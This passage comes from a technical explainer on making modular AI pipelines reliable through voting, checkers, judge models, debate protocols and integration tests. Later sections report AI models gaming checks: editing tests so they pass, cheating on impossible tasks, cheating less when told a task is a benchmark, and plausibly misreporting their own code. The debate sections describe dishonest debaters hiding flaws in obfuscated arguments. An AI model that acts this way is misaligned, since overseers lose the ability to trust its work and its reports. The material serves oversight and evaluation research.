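Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Consider a sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Now reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. Dividing one probability by the other gives (p / (1 − p))^k, whatever j is. The right answer is therefore (p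 / (1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, and it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If the task has s steps and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s).

With p = 0.99, (1 − p) / p is 1/99. A lead of k = 3 then gives about a 1 in 970,000 chance of a wrong decision on each move, and a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Raising k to 4 increases the chance of completing them all to 99%. The model's own error rate matters just as much. Short replies from gpt-4.1-mini were wrong about once in 1,000 moves, and at that rate the chance of completing every move is 99.9% with k = 3 and 35% with k = 2.

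The right answer's lead grows by an average of 2p − 1 per vote, so reaching a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) votes. With p = 0.99 and k = 4, that is only 4.1 votes per move, or about 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle. A longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Each additional vote of lead makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead of five instead of four. The lead therefore grows in proportion to ln s, and the total number of calls in proportion to s ln s.

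The cost grows much faster if each call has to make m moves. All the moves in a reply are right with probability p^m, and two replies agree only if they match on every move. As m grows, most replies contain some error and match no other reply, so the program pays for votes that count for nothing. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of generating one move. With p = 0.99 and the same k, ten moves per call cost 9% more than one, 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much.

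This formula leaves out the instructions, which every call has to include. Ten moves per call would need only a tenth as many copies of the rules and strategy, and that saving could easily outweigh the extra 9%. The formula rules out very long calls, but it does not show that one move per call is cheapest.

### Discarding confused replies

Developers often write programs to repair badly formatted replies rather than discard them. Meyerson and colleagues did this in their early tests, but found that such replies were also more likely to be wrong. The error rate also rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 once a reply passed about 700 tokens. In one example, the model wrongly treated moving a disk from underneath another as legal. It then listed three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and kept contradicting itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

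Few replies were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It helped by preventing correlated errors, which tend to occur together. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. When the program repaired bad formatting and accepted long replies, both votes were wrong far more often. Discarding badly formatted and long replies removed many of these double errors and required only the extra calls to replace them. The length limit should come from a trial on the task itself, because on some tasks a long reply may reflect careful work.

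### When the votes are wrong together

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. Disk 13 was alone on the middle peg, and the third peg held 11 disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. The program listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in some replies the model mistook the first number on the list, 14, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the third peg, which was illegal. These replies all gave the same move but different resulting positions, some with 13 at the start of the list and others with it at the end. The program counted replies as the same answer only if they matched exactly, so the wrong votes split between two answers, and the right answer eventually won.

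If a wrong answer is more common than the right one at some step, more voting makes things worse. When the right answer comes up 40% of the time and there is a single wrong alternative, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten produces it 1.7% of the time. A small trial may miss such a step. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But 10,000 moves are about 1% of the puzzle, so the trial had about a 1% chance of including move 10,241.

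*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle on which voting can fail. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty square between them, and the player swaps the colours by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the models received the strategy, made one move per call, and voted until one answer led by three votes. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle on every run when n was 14 (224 moves), never when n was 15 (255 moves), and on 96% of runs when n was 16 (288 moves). Small random errors could not produce this pattern. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time.

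Pushkin and Abbé solved this by giving the model a little more to do in each call. If the separate replies about a move all agree, the program accepts their answer. If they disagree, it asks the model to plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then settles the disputed move by a vote among the plans. Looking ahead apparently helps the model notice when a move leads to trouble. With this method GPT-5.2 solved n = 15 on every run, though a Qwen3 model did worse at n = 14, falling from 100% to 84%. The smallest possible module is not always the most reliable, since at larger sizes GPT-5.2 without voting also did better when it could make as many moves per call as it liked than when it made one at a time.

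The method cannot correct an error that all the replies share, because the program never asks for a plan. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so mixing models in the vote might help, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one bad wording cannot cause errors in every reply.

### Voting on less regular tasks

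MAKER's result depends on features of the puzzle that many tasks lack.

| What voting needs | Towers of Hanoi | Reading a trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and strategy known in advance | One rule determines every move | The contract defines the figures, but the model has to find them |
| A small amount of information to pass on | Three lists of disks and the last move | A full report with tables and appendices |
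| Answers that a program can compare | Moves and positions match exactly or not at all | Numbers can match, but quotations and assumptions will vary |
| Nearly independent errors | Very few moves go wrong repeatedly | A confusing table may mislead most runs |

In the drug review, the program could take votes on the status and the numbers, then save one complete record from the winning side. If each run is right 95% of the time, the chance of reading all 40 reports correctly without voting is 13%. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 99.4%, but takes about 133 runs instead of 40. But if two of the reports contain a table that the model misreads 70% of the time, voting lowers the chance of getting both right from 9% to 0.5%. The developer can limit the damage by capping the number of votes and returning "unclear" if no answer has won by then. This catches split votes, but not a table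 that the model misreads in nearly every run.

Attempts on less regular tasks have had mixed results. Meyerson and colleagues built a version of MAKER for multiplying large numbers, in which agents vote on how to split the problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) reports an average of 71.3% across eight benchmarks for a voting system of four agents based on Qwen3-8B, compared with 58.8% for a single agent. Voting removed about 30% of the failures, which is useful but far from the near-perfect Hanoi result.

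In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply voting to business tasks such as processing financial documents, and group answers by meaning instead of requiring an exact match. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software, and report a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability. That is also the ratio between the 5% error rate they assume for each call and their target of 3.4 errors per million, so the figure may come more from their formula than from measurement. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If 1% of documents misled every model in the same way, adding votes could not bring the error rate below 10,000 per million.

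### What models do unaided

Stronger models need less help with short tasks but still have trouble with long ones. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles that they could make gradually harder. Accuracy was high on easy versions and then dropped sharply, often by more than half, at a point that depended on the puzzle. Such a drop can come from small errors accumulating over many moves, even if the model is still reasoning. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model completes a 6-disk Hanoi puzzle (63 moves) 94% of the time and a 12-disk one (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. In the Hanoi experiment in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), where the models received an explicit algorithm, the failures were consistent with this accumulation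 of errors.

*Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) reports a more recent test, which used simulated scientific investigations. A strong model at a very high reasoning setting solved most short investigations, but only 8 of the 14 that had eight stages. A reference program solved 13 of those 14.

Ordinary code can handle many tasks without voting or a stronger model. A few lines can solve the Towers of Hanoi with any number of disks, and models that fail to write out all the moves can write that code. Meyerson and colleagues knew this and chose the puzzle only to test long execution. Besides the record and pooling modules, the drug-review team can turn the outcome module's subtraction into code, which usually gives the same result every time.

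### Putting a success rate in the contract

A contract can specify repeatability as a tested success rate. The developer collects inputs with known correct results, runs the module on each one several times, and counts the runs that meet every clause of the contract. If the module uses voting, the whole vote counts as one run.

The contract should give a lower confidence limit as well as the observed success rate. If every run succeeds, the limit can be calculated in the same way as for sampled programs that all behave alike. With 95% confidence, 59 successful runs support a success rate of at least 95%, and about 300 support at least 99%. Failures lower the limit. With 196 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate is 98% and the limit is 95.5%.

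These calculations assume independent runs, and repeated runs on one input are not independent. Suppose the 200 runs consist of five runs on each of 40 test reports, and all four failures come from the same report. The developer has then found one difficult report in 40, and has learned little about how common such reports are. It is safer to count reports. The module succeeded on all five runs for 39 of the 40, so the developer can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 88.7% of similar reports. The outcome module's contract could then gain two clauses:

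| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | On 39 of 40 test reports, all five runs met every other clause. With 95% confidence, the same is true of at least 88.7% of similar reports. The test reports were in English and described trials of blood pressure drugs. |
| Retesting | Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the voting rule or the software that runs the model. |

The required success rate depends on how the output is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone. For the drug review, a 90% chance of reading all 40 reports correctly requires a success rate of 99.74% per report. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the team would need to test the module on about 1,140 reports with known answers and find no failures. Few teams have that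 many reports, so most have to check the module's results as it produces them.

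## Checking the result of each part

A module that reads trial reports correctly 95% of the time will get about two of the 40 wrong, and the wrong records may look as tidy as the correct ones. A developer therefore needs a way to reject bad results before other modules use them. A program, a model or a person has to check each result against the criteria in the contract.

### Kinds of check

| Check | Use in the drug review | Suits | What it can miss |
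|---|---|---|---|
| Test: a program examines a result against stated conditions | Does the effect lie between its confidence limits? | Conditions that a developer can write as code | Wrong results that meet every condition |
| Proof: a proof checker confirms every step of a logical argument | Can the store ever hold two records for one group of patients? | Code and mathematics with exact requirements | A gap between the theorem and what the developer wanted |
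| Trusted reference: comparison with an answer obtained another way | Does a second statistics program give the same pooled result? | Calculations, and new versions of an old module | Mistakes that both answers share |
| Judge model: a model applies written criteria | Does each figure match the passage quoted for it? | Large numbers of results in prose | Errors that mislead both models |
| Person | Does the benefit justify the side effects? | Important results with criteria that are hard to write down | Slips in long or tedious material |

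Unlike a test, which covers only the cases it tries, a proof covers every possible input. Proofs used to take too much work for most projects, but they are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a program can verify every step. Someone still has to read the theorem to check that it covers everything the program should do. For example, a theorem that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order is also true of a program that always returns an empty list.

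A person's reading of a few reports can serve as a trusted reference for the rest. If four of the 40 records are wrong, rereading ten reports chosen at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one error.

Developers often combine checks, starting with those that use the fewest resources. In the drug review, each record could first go through the schema check and the outcome module's other automatic tests. A judge model could then compare figures with quotations in only the records that pass, and a person could read the cases it flags as doubtful.

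### Weak judges and strong critics

A judge model is most useful if it can be cheaper to run than the model it checks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution and argued for it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In a second condition, the stronger model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution.

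With a critic, three of the five judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself. The other two judges did not improve. Their critics were no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and these judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

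Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one solution, one critique and one verdict are probably enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. But a developer can easily test the explanation by having the proposed critic and judge each grade some results with known answers. If the critic does no better than the judge, it is unlikely to improve results enough to justify the extra tokens.

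### What a checker adds to a chain

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and all of them have to be right. Without checks, the task succeeds 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good results, and repeat any step whose result it rejects. A single run of a step can end in three ways:

- The result is good and the checker accepts it: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%.
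- The result is wrong and the checker accepts it: 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%.
- The checker rejects the result, and the step runs again: 8.75%.

Of the accepted results, 90.25 / 91.25 = 98.9% are good, so the chance that all 20 are good is 0.989²⁰, or about 80%. The task takes about 22 runs instead of 20, not counting the checks.

Missed errors reduce the success rate more than false alarms do. A checker that caught 95% of errors would raise the rate to 95%. One that still caught 80% of errors but wrongly rejected 20% of good results would lower it only to 77%, and would use 26 runs.

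Checking every step is also better than checking only at the end. If an equally good checker checked only the final result, and a rejection meant starting again, the task would succeed 73% of the time and take about 43 step runs. These figures are optimistic because a final result is usually harder to check than a single step.

These figures assume that a step has a 95% chance of success each time it is repeated. If 5% of steps are instead too hard for the module and fail every time, the program repeats each hard step until the checker misses the error, and the success rate falls back to 36%. Sending rejected results to a person is safer. If the person always gets them right, the task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and the person sees fewer than two steps per task. A developer who prefers automatic retries should at least limit their number.

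Steps can also become harder as a task gets longer. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a 2020 model, work out nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 one operation at a time. It got 66% of problems right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. If each level had been as hard as the first, the last two figures would have been 44% and 29%. When the model had to give the answer directly, it got only 15%, 4% and 2% right, so splitting helped even though the errors accumulated.

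### Judging an argument one step at a time

These calculations take the checker's accuracy as given. A central question for factored cognition was whether people can check a step accurately without seeing the rest of the work. Ought (2020) tested this with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

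Each judge saw one step of an argument, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, but never the review itself. The judge estimated how likely the step's claim was to be true, given that evidence. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

The results cover 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People made 2,722 judgments, including those on simpler versions of the same arguments. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When people judged arguments with subclaims, ten true claims and one false claim passed. This means 91% of the claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed.

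Ought chose the passing rule after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on it. The successful rule accepted a step if almost every judge rated it above 23%, which gave great weight to the most sceptical judge. Under a more ordinary rule requiring about three-quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50%, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Many also judged several steps of one argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had influenced them. The experiment did not establish that arguments with subclaims were easier to judge than those with quotations alone.

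In eight of the nine false claims, judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight a single step was still too complicated. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the political statement, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none included the claim that the politics caused the excitement. In fact, the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Rebuttals had to be quotations, so the second expert could not point out the missing link.

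Another false claim was that the activists in a film were in high school. The review called them "kids" and "brats", but it meant that they were immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, and the expert had only 200 characters to rebut it.

A judge model in the drug review could make the same mistakes. If it is given only a figure and the sentence quoted to support it, it can't account for a footnote elsewhere in the report that corrects the figure. The developer could give the judge the whole report, or have a critic read the report and state in its own words what the quotation leaves out.

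### Do the steps explain the answer?

Checking a model's steps is of little use if the model reached its answer some other way. Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question made explanations more faithful. The experiments used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

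With chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one piece of text. With factored decomposition, it wrote subquestions (what kind of animal is Scooby-Doo, how big is that breed, how big is a pouch), answered each in a separate context, then used the answers to choose an option. With a third method, it wrote the subquestions and answers in a single context.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
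|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed when the researchers added mistakes to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading cue, in percentage points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Having the model write subquestions was enough to make its answer depend more on its stated reasoning. Misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, had less effect only when the model answered the subquestions in separate contexts, presumably because those contexts did not include the cue. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points.

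These measures are indirect. An answer that changes when a step changes must depend on that step, but the step may still be false, and the model may have left out other influences on its answer. The model is also long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Results from newer models still need checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 misreported its own programs. It gave numbers slightly different from those in the code, and the difference mattered to what the code did. The model's account was so plausible that peralice at first thought the program that had flagged the runs was faulty. A check should therefore examine the work itself and use the model's description only as a guide to where to look.

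### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Ought's experts were trying to produce clear arguments, but a dishonest system could split an argument so that its flaw is hard to find. This matters for debate, a method proposed in 2018 in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Each round narrows the dispute to one part of the previous claim. An argument about a large program might end with which version of a software library the program uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

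In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which people debated physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error. To build one of these "obfuscated arguments", the debater supports the wrong answer with subclaims that sound relevant but are hard to judge, then defends each subclaim with more of the same kind.

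Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. At least one of these subclaims must be false. If an opponent could always identify a false one, they could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, but factoring RSA-2048 is believed to be beyond any existing computer.

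Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments worried them more, because the honest ones were also long and would fail if one step was wrong. Almost every step a judge looked at was correct, in both the honest and the dishonest arguments.

Random checking is unlikely to find a single wrong step in a long argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 steps were wrong, the same 20 checks would have at least an 88% chance of finding an error when the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few, and that many important decisions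 rest on arguments that are neither.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
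4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error, and only if she named its direction correctly. Suppose she makes a false argument with ten subclaims, and neither of them knows which one is wrong. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

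Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can avoid losing on average to any dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning that conclusion would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 20 steps that must all be right, ρ is 20. Many modular tasks are chains of this kind, and the method suits them poorly.

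The judge rejects a correct argument if it is too unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. The protocol also limits the number of subclaims at each step. Bob's work grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, so 10 subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects the original theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

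A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), is simpler and gives a guarantee for each question rather than on average. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob then either defeats her by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors, or disputes a subclaim picked at random. If Alice claims that two-thirds of papers support her when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support her, so a random pick has at least a 25% chance of exposing her. If she cites 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

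With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, a single debate catches a false claim at least one time in 4³ = 64, and 191 debates catch it with 95% probability. Checking every subclaim, with 99 at each split, would take nearly a million checks. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. The limit Barnes and Christiano described therefore holds for such protocols, and developers can work around it only by finding more robust arguments.

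The drug-review team can apply the same reasoning without a debate. Suppose the team has recorded 30 of the 40 trials as favouring the drug. The statement that most trials favour it is then false only if at least ten of those 30 records are wrong. If ten are wrong, a person who rereads seven of the 30 trials at random has a 96% chance of finding an error. If the team has recorded only 21 trials as favouring the drug, a single error would make the statement false, so the person has to reread all 21.

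Experiments have not yet shown that AI systems can learn the prover-estimator method. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not improve reliably, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Many subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but they also list the small models and shallow arguments among their limitations. They did not measure obfuscation, and because their models could not yet split claims sensibly, the experiment is a poor test of what happens when models split claims dishonestly.

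### When the test becomes the target

A module that tries to pass a check may pass it without doing the task. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that counts the word "The" in a file, and the tests are three files that contain it 4, 0 and 17 times. The agent could write a program that recognises the three files and returns those numbers, or it could edit the tests. Li and colleagues note that when a training task is even slightly misconfigured, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some systems have gone on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding.

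Laboratories measure this with tasks that have no legitimate solution, so that a model can appear to succeed only by cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes such a test. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without such an instruction and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Because the tasks were designed to provoke cheating, these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, but they suggest that a developer cannot rely on an instruction to prevent it.

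More recent models cheat less on some tests, but they may also recognise the tests. Peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own evaluations does not establish reliability in other settings.

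A developer can prevent the agent from editing the tests by keeping them where it has no permission to change them. Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, prevent it from writing a program that only recognises the test cases. For the word-counting program, the developer can generate a new file for every check and insert "The" a known number of times. Hidden tests don't catch a misunderstanding that is also in the tests, so if the developer forgot that capitals matter, the hidden files will contain the same mistake.

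Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If they miss 5% of wrong programs, and an agent submits 20 different wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An agent that sees which submissions fail can use that information to raise the chance further. The developer can limit the number of attempts, report only whether a program passed, and keep a final set of tests for a single use at the end.

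Using different kinds of checks helps to the extent that they miss different errors. In the 20-step example, adding a second checker as good as the first raises the success rate from 80% to 95% if the two make independent mistakes. If they miss exactly the same errors, the rate stays at about 80%. Two copies of one judge model with slightly different prompts are likely to miss many of the same errors, while a program that recalculates a figure and a person who reads the original table probably have fewer misses in common.

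To check a module that reads documents, a developer can mix in some documents with known answers. The drug-review team could add five such reports to the 40 real ones and see whether the outcome module reads them correctly. Five is a small sample, since a module that misreads 10% of reports would still get all five right 59% of the time. The added reports also have to look like the others, because a model that can tell them apart may read them more accurately than the real ones.

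## Joining the parts

Modules that each pass their own checks can still fail when joined. Often one module relies on something that another module's contract doesn't guarantee. In other cases, the system fails a requirement that applies only to the whole, so no module's contract includes it.

### Matching guarantees to assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of working out from contracts alone whether modules fit together. Each module has an assumption, which corresponds to its precondition, and a guarantee, which corresponds to its postcondition. When one module feeds another, the developer has to establish three things:

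1. The input to the system satisfies the first module's assumption.
2. The first module's guarantee implies the second module's assumption.
3. The second module's guarantee implies what the client wants.

In the drug review, the outcome module finds each trial's effect and confidence interval, and the pooling module combines them. Suppose the outcome module guarantees that ci_low ≤ effect ≤ ci_high. The pooling module gives each trial a weight of 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, so that precise trials count for more. It calculates SE from the width of the interval, and therefore assumes that ci_low < ci_high, but the guarantee allows the two limits to be equal. A trial of 30,000 patients could be so precise that its report, which rounds to whole numbers, gives −9 for the effect and both limits. The outcome module copies these figures correctly, and the pooling module then divides by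 zero, even though neither module has broken its contract.

The developer can fix either module. The outcome module could return "unclear" when the limits are equal, which strengthens its guarantee about the records it does return. Or the pooling module could accept equal limits and treat the interval as 1 mmHg wide, the widest it could have been before rounding, which weakens its assumption.

Some assumptions concern a whole set of results. For example, the pooling module also assumes that no two records share patients. A trial published twice breaks this assumption, and a single report can too. Suppose a trial gives 90 patients a low dose, 90 a high dose and 90 a placebo. If the calling program requests the results for each dose separately, the outcome module returns two correct records that both include the same 90 placebo patients. The pooling module then counts 180 placebo patients,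 and its result looks more precise than it is. No guarantee about a single record can prevent this, so the calling program has to check the full set.

Two modules that depend on each other can both meet their contracts forever without producing anything. This happens, for example, if a coding agent finishes its work only after a reviewer approves it, and the reviewer approves only finished work. To rule this out, the developer has to show that each module relies only on what the other has already done.

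With language models, the guarantees hold only some of the time. Suppose one module meets its guarantee in 98% of runs, and the next succeeds in 97% of runs when its assumption holds. The pair should succeed about 95% of the time (0.98 × 0.97). But the 97% was measured on a particular set of test inputs. Suppose 90% of those were short documents, which the second module handles correctly 99% of the time, and 10% were long ones, which it handles correctly 79% of the time. If half the documents the first module sends are long, the second module's success rate falls to 89%, and the pair's falls to about 87%.

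*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a mismatch in a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents assumed, without checking, that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and settled on a confident probability. In another case, exchanging criticism led to pressure to agree, which suppressed a correct minority view.

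### Unit tests and integration tests

A unit test runs one module by itself, an integration test runs two or more together, and a system test runs everything. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) shows the difference with two blog plugins. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiley. Both pass their unit tests. But if the smiley plugin runs first, it changes the last two characters of "[:weather:]", and the weather plugin no longer recognises the text.

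An integration test finds this fault by running the weather plugin's own test with the other plugin switched on. Running the weather plugin first fixes the fault. Knowing which combinations to test is harder. A program can test all 190 pairs of twenty plugins one by one, but the plugins can be switched on and off in more than a million combinations.

An integration test for the drug review could run the outcome, record and pooling modules together on five reports, including the trial with two doses, and compare the pooled result with a statistician's. This would reveal that the placebo group was counted twice, which a unit test on a single record cannot show.

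A system test is still necessary after that. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. Parts that look harmless can also form a harmful system, so someone has to check some properties, such as safety, for the whole system.

Developers can also design a system to tolerate interactions they have not foreseen, and Kästner and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is isolation, as on Android phones, where apps cannot read each other's files. The other is a default rule for settling conflicts. If a self-driving car's cruise control, map and emergency brake output different speeds, the car can always use the lowest. Such rules are specific to their subject, so a developer could not use the speed rule to settle a conflict between two readings of a trial report.

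### Why learned components are harder to join

A program that calculates income tax is easy to divide because every part has a right answer. Kästner and colleagues split it into income, deductions and the text of the tax return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the income part is at fault. Fixing that part can expose other bugs that were already there.

Their contrasting example is a photo-captioning system, made of three machine-learning models, that Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. A detector lists the objects in the picture with a confidence score for each, a language model writes 500 sentences using those words, and a ranking model picks the best one. The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model had then written an odd sentence about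 it, and the ranking model had chosen that sentence. It was impossible to say which model to repair, because nobody had specified exactly what any of them should do with doubtful input.

Improving one part can even make the result worse. The system described another picture as "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of objects, the new caption included a nonexistent person wearing glasses and holding the bear. The correct list gave more weight to the glasses, and the language model probably rated a person wearing them as more likely than a toy wearing them.

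In the 2015 Google paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues call this problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". One of their examples is a group of models that vote. Suppose three models vote on whether each of ten photographs shows a dog. Model A is wrong about photographs 1, 2 and 3, model B about 4 and 5, and model C about 6 and 7. No two models are wrong about the same photograph, so the majority is always right. A new version of A makes only two mistakes, on photographs 4 and 6. But B is also wrong about 4 and C is also wrong about 6, so the majority is now wrong about both, and the group's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

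Corrections also cause entanglement. Suppose the outcome module in the drug review often leaves out minus signs, so the team adds a step that makes every effect negative. If the team later switches to a better model that gets the signs right, the old correction will turn a reported 2 mmHg rise in blood pressure into a 2 mmHg fall. Sculley and colleagues warn that such corrections can reach a point where improving any single component harms the system.

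Language models are easier to join than the models in these examples, because they can read a contract and usually follow it. But developers adjust prompts until the whole system works, which can make one module's instructions depend on how another module's model happens to behave. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen version of any input that other components rely on until someone has vetted the new one. For language models, this means staying on a fixed model version and rerunning the integration tests before changing it. Kästner and colleagues are fairly optimistic about imperfect divisions. Most blog plugins, for example, work well together even though nobody has tested every combination.

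### How teams of agents fail

The best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, it covers 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, which a language model labelled with 14 kinds of failure. The table gives each kind's share of all failures.

| Category | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
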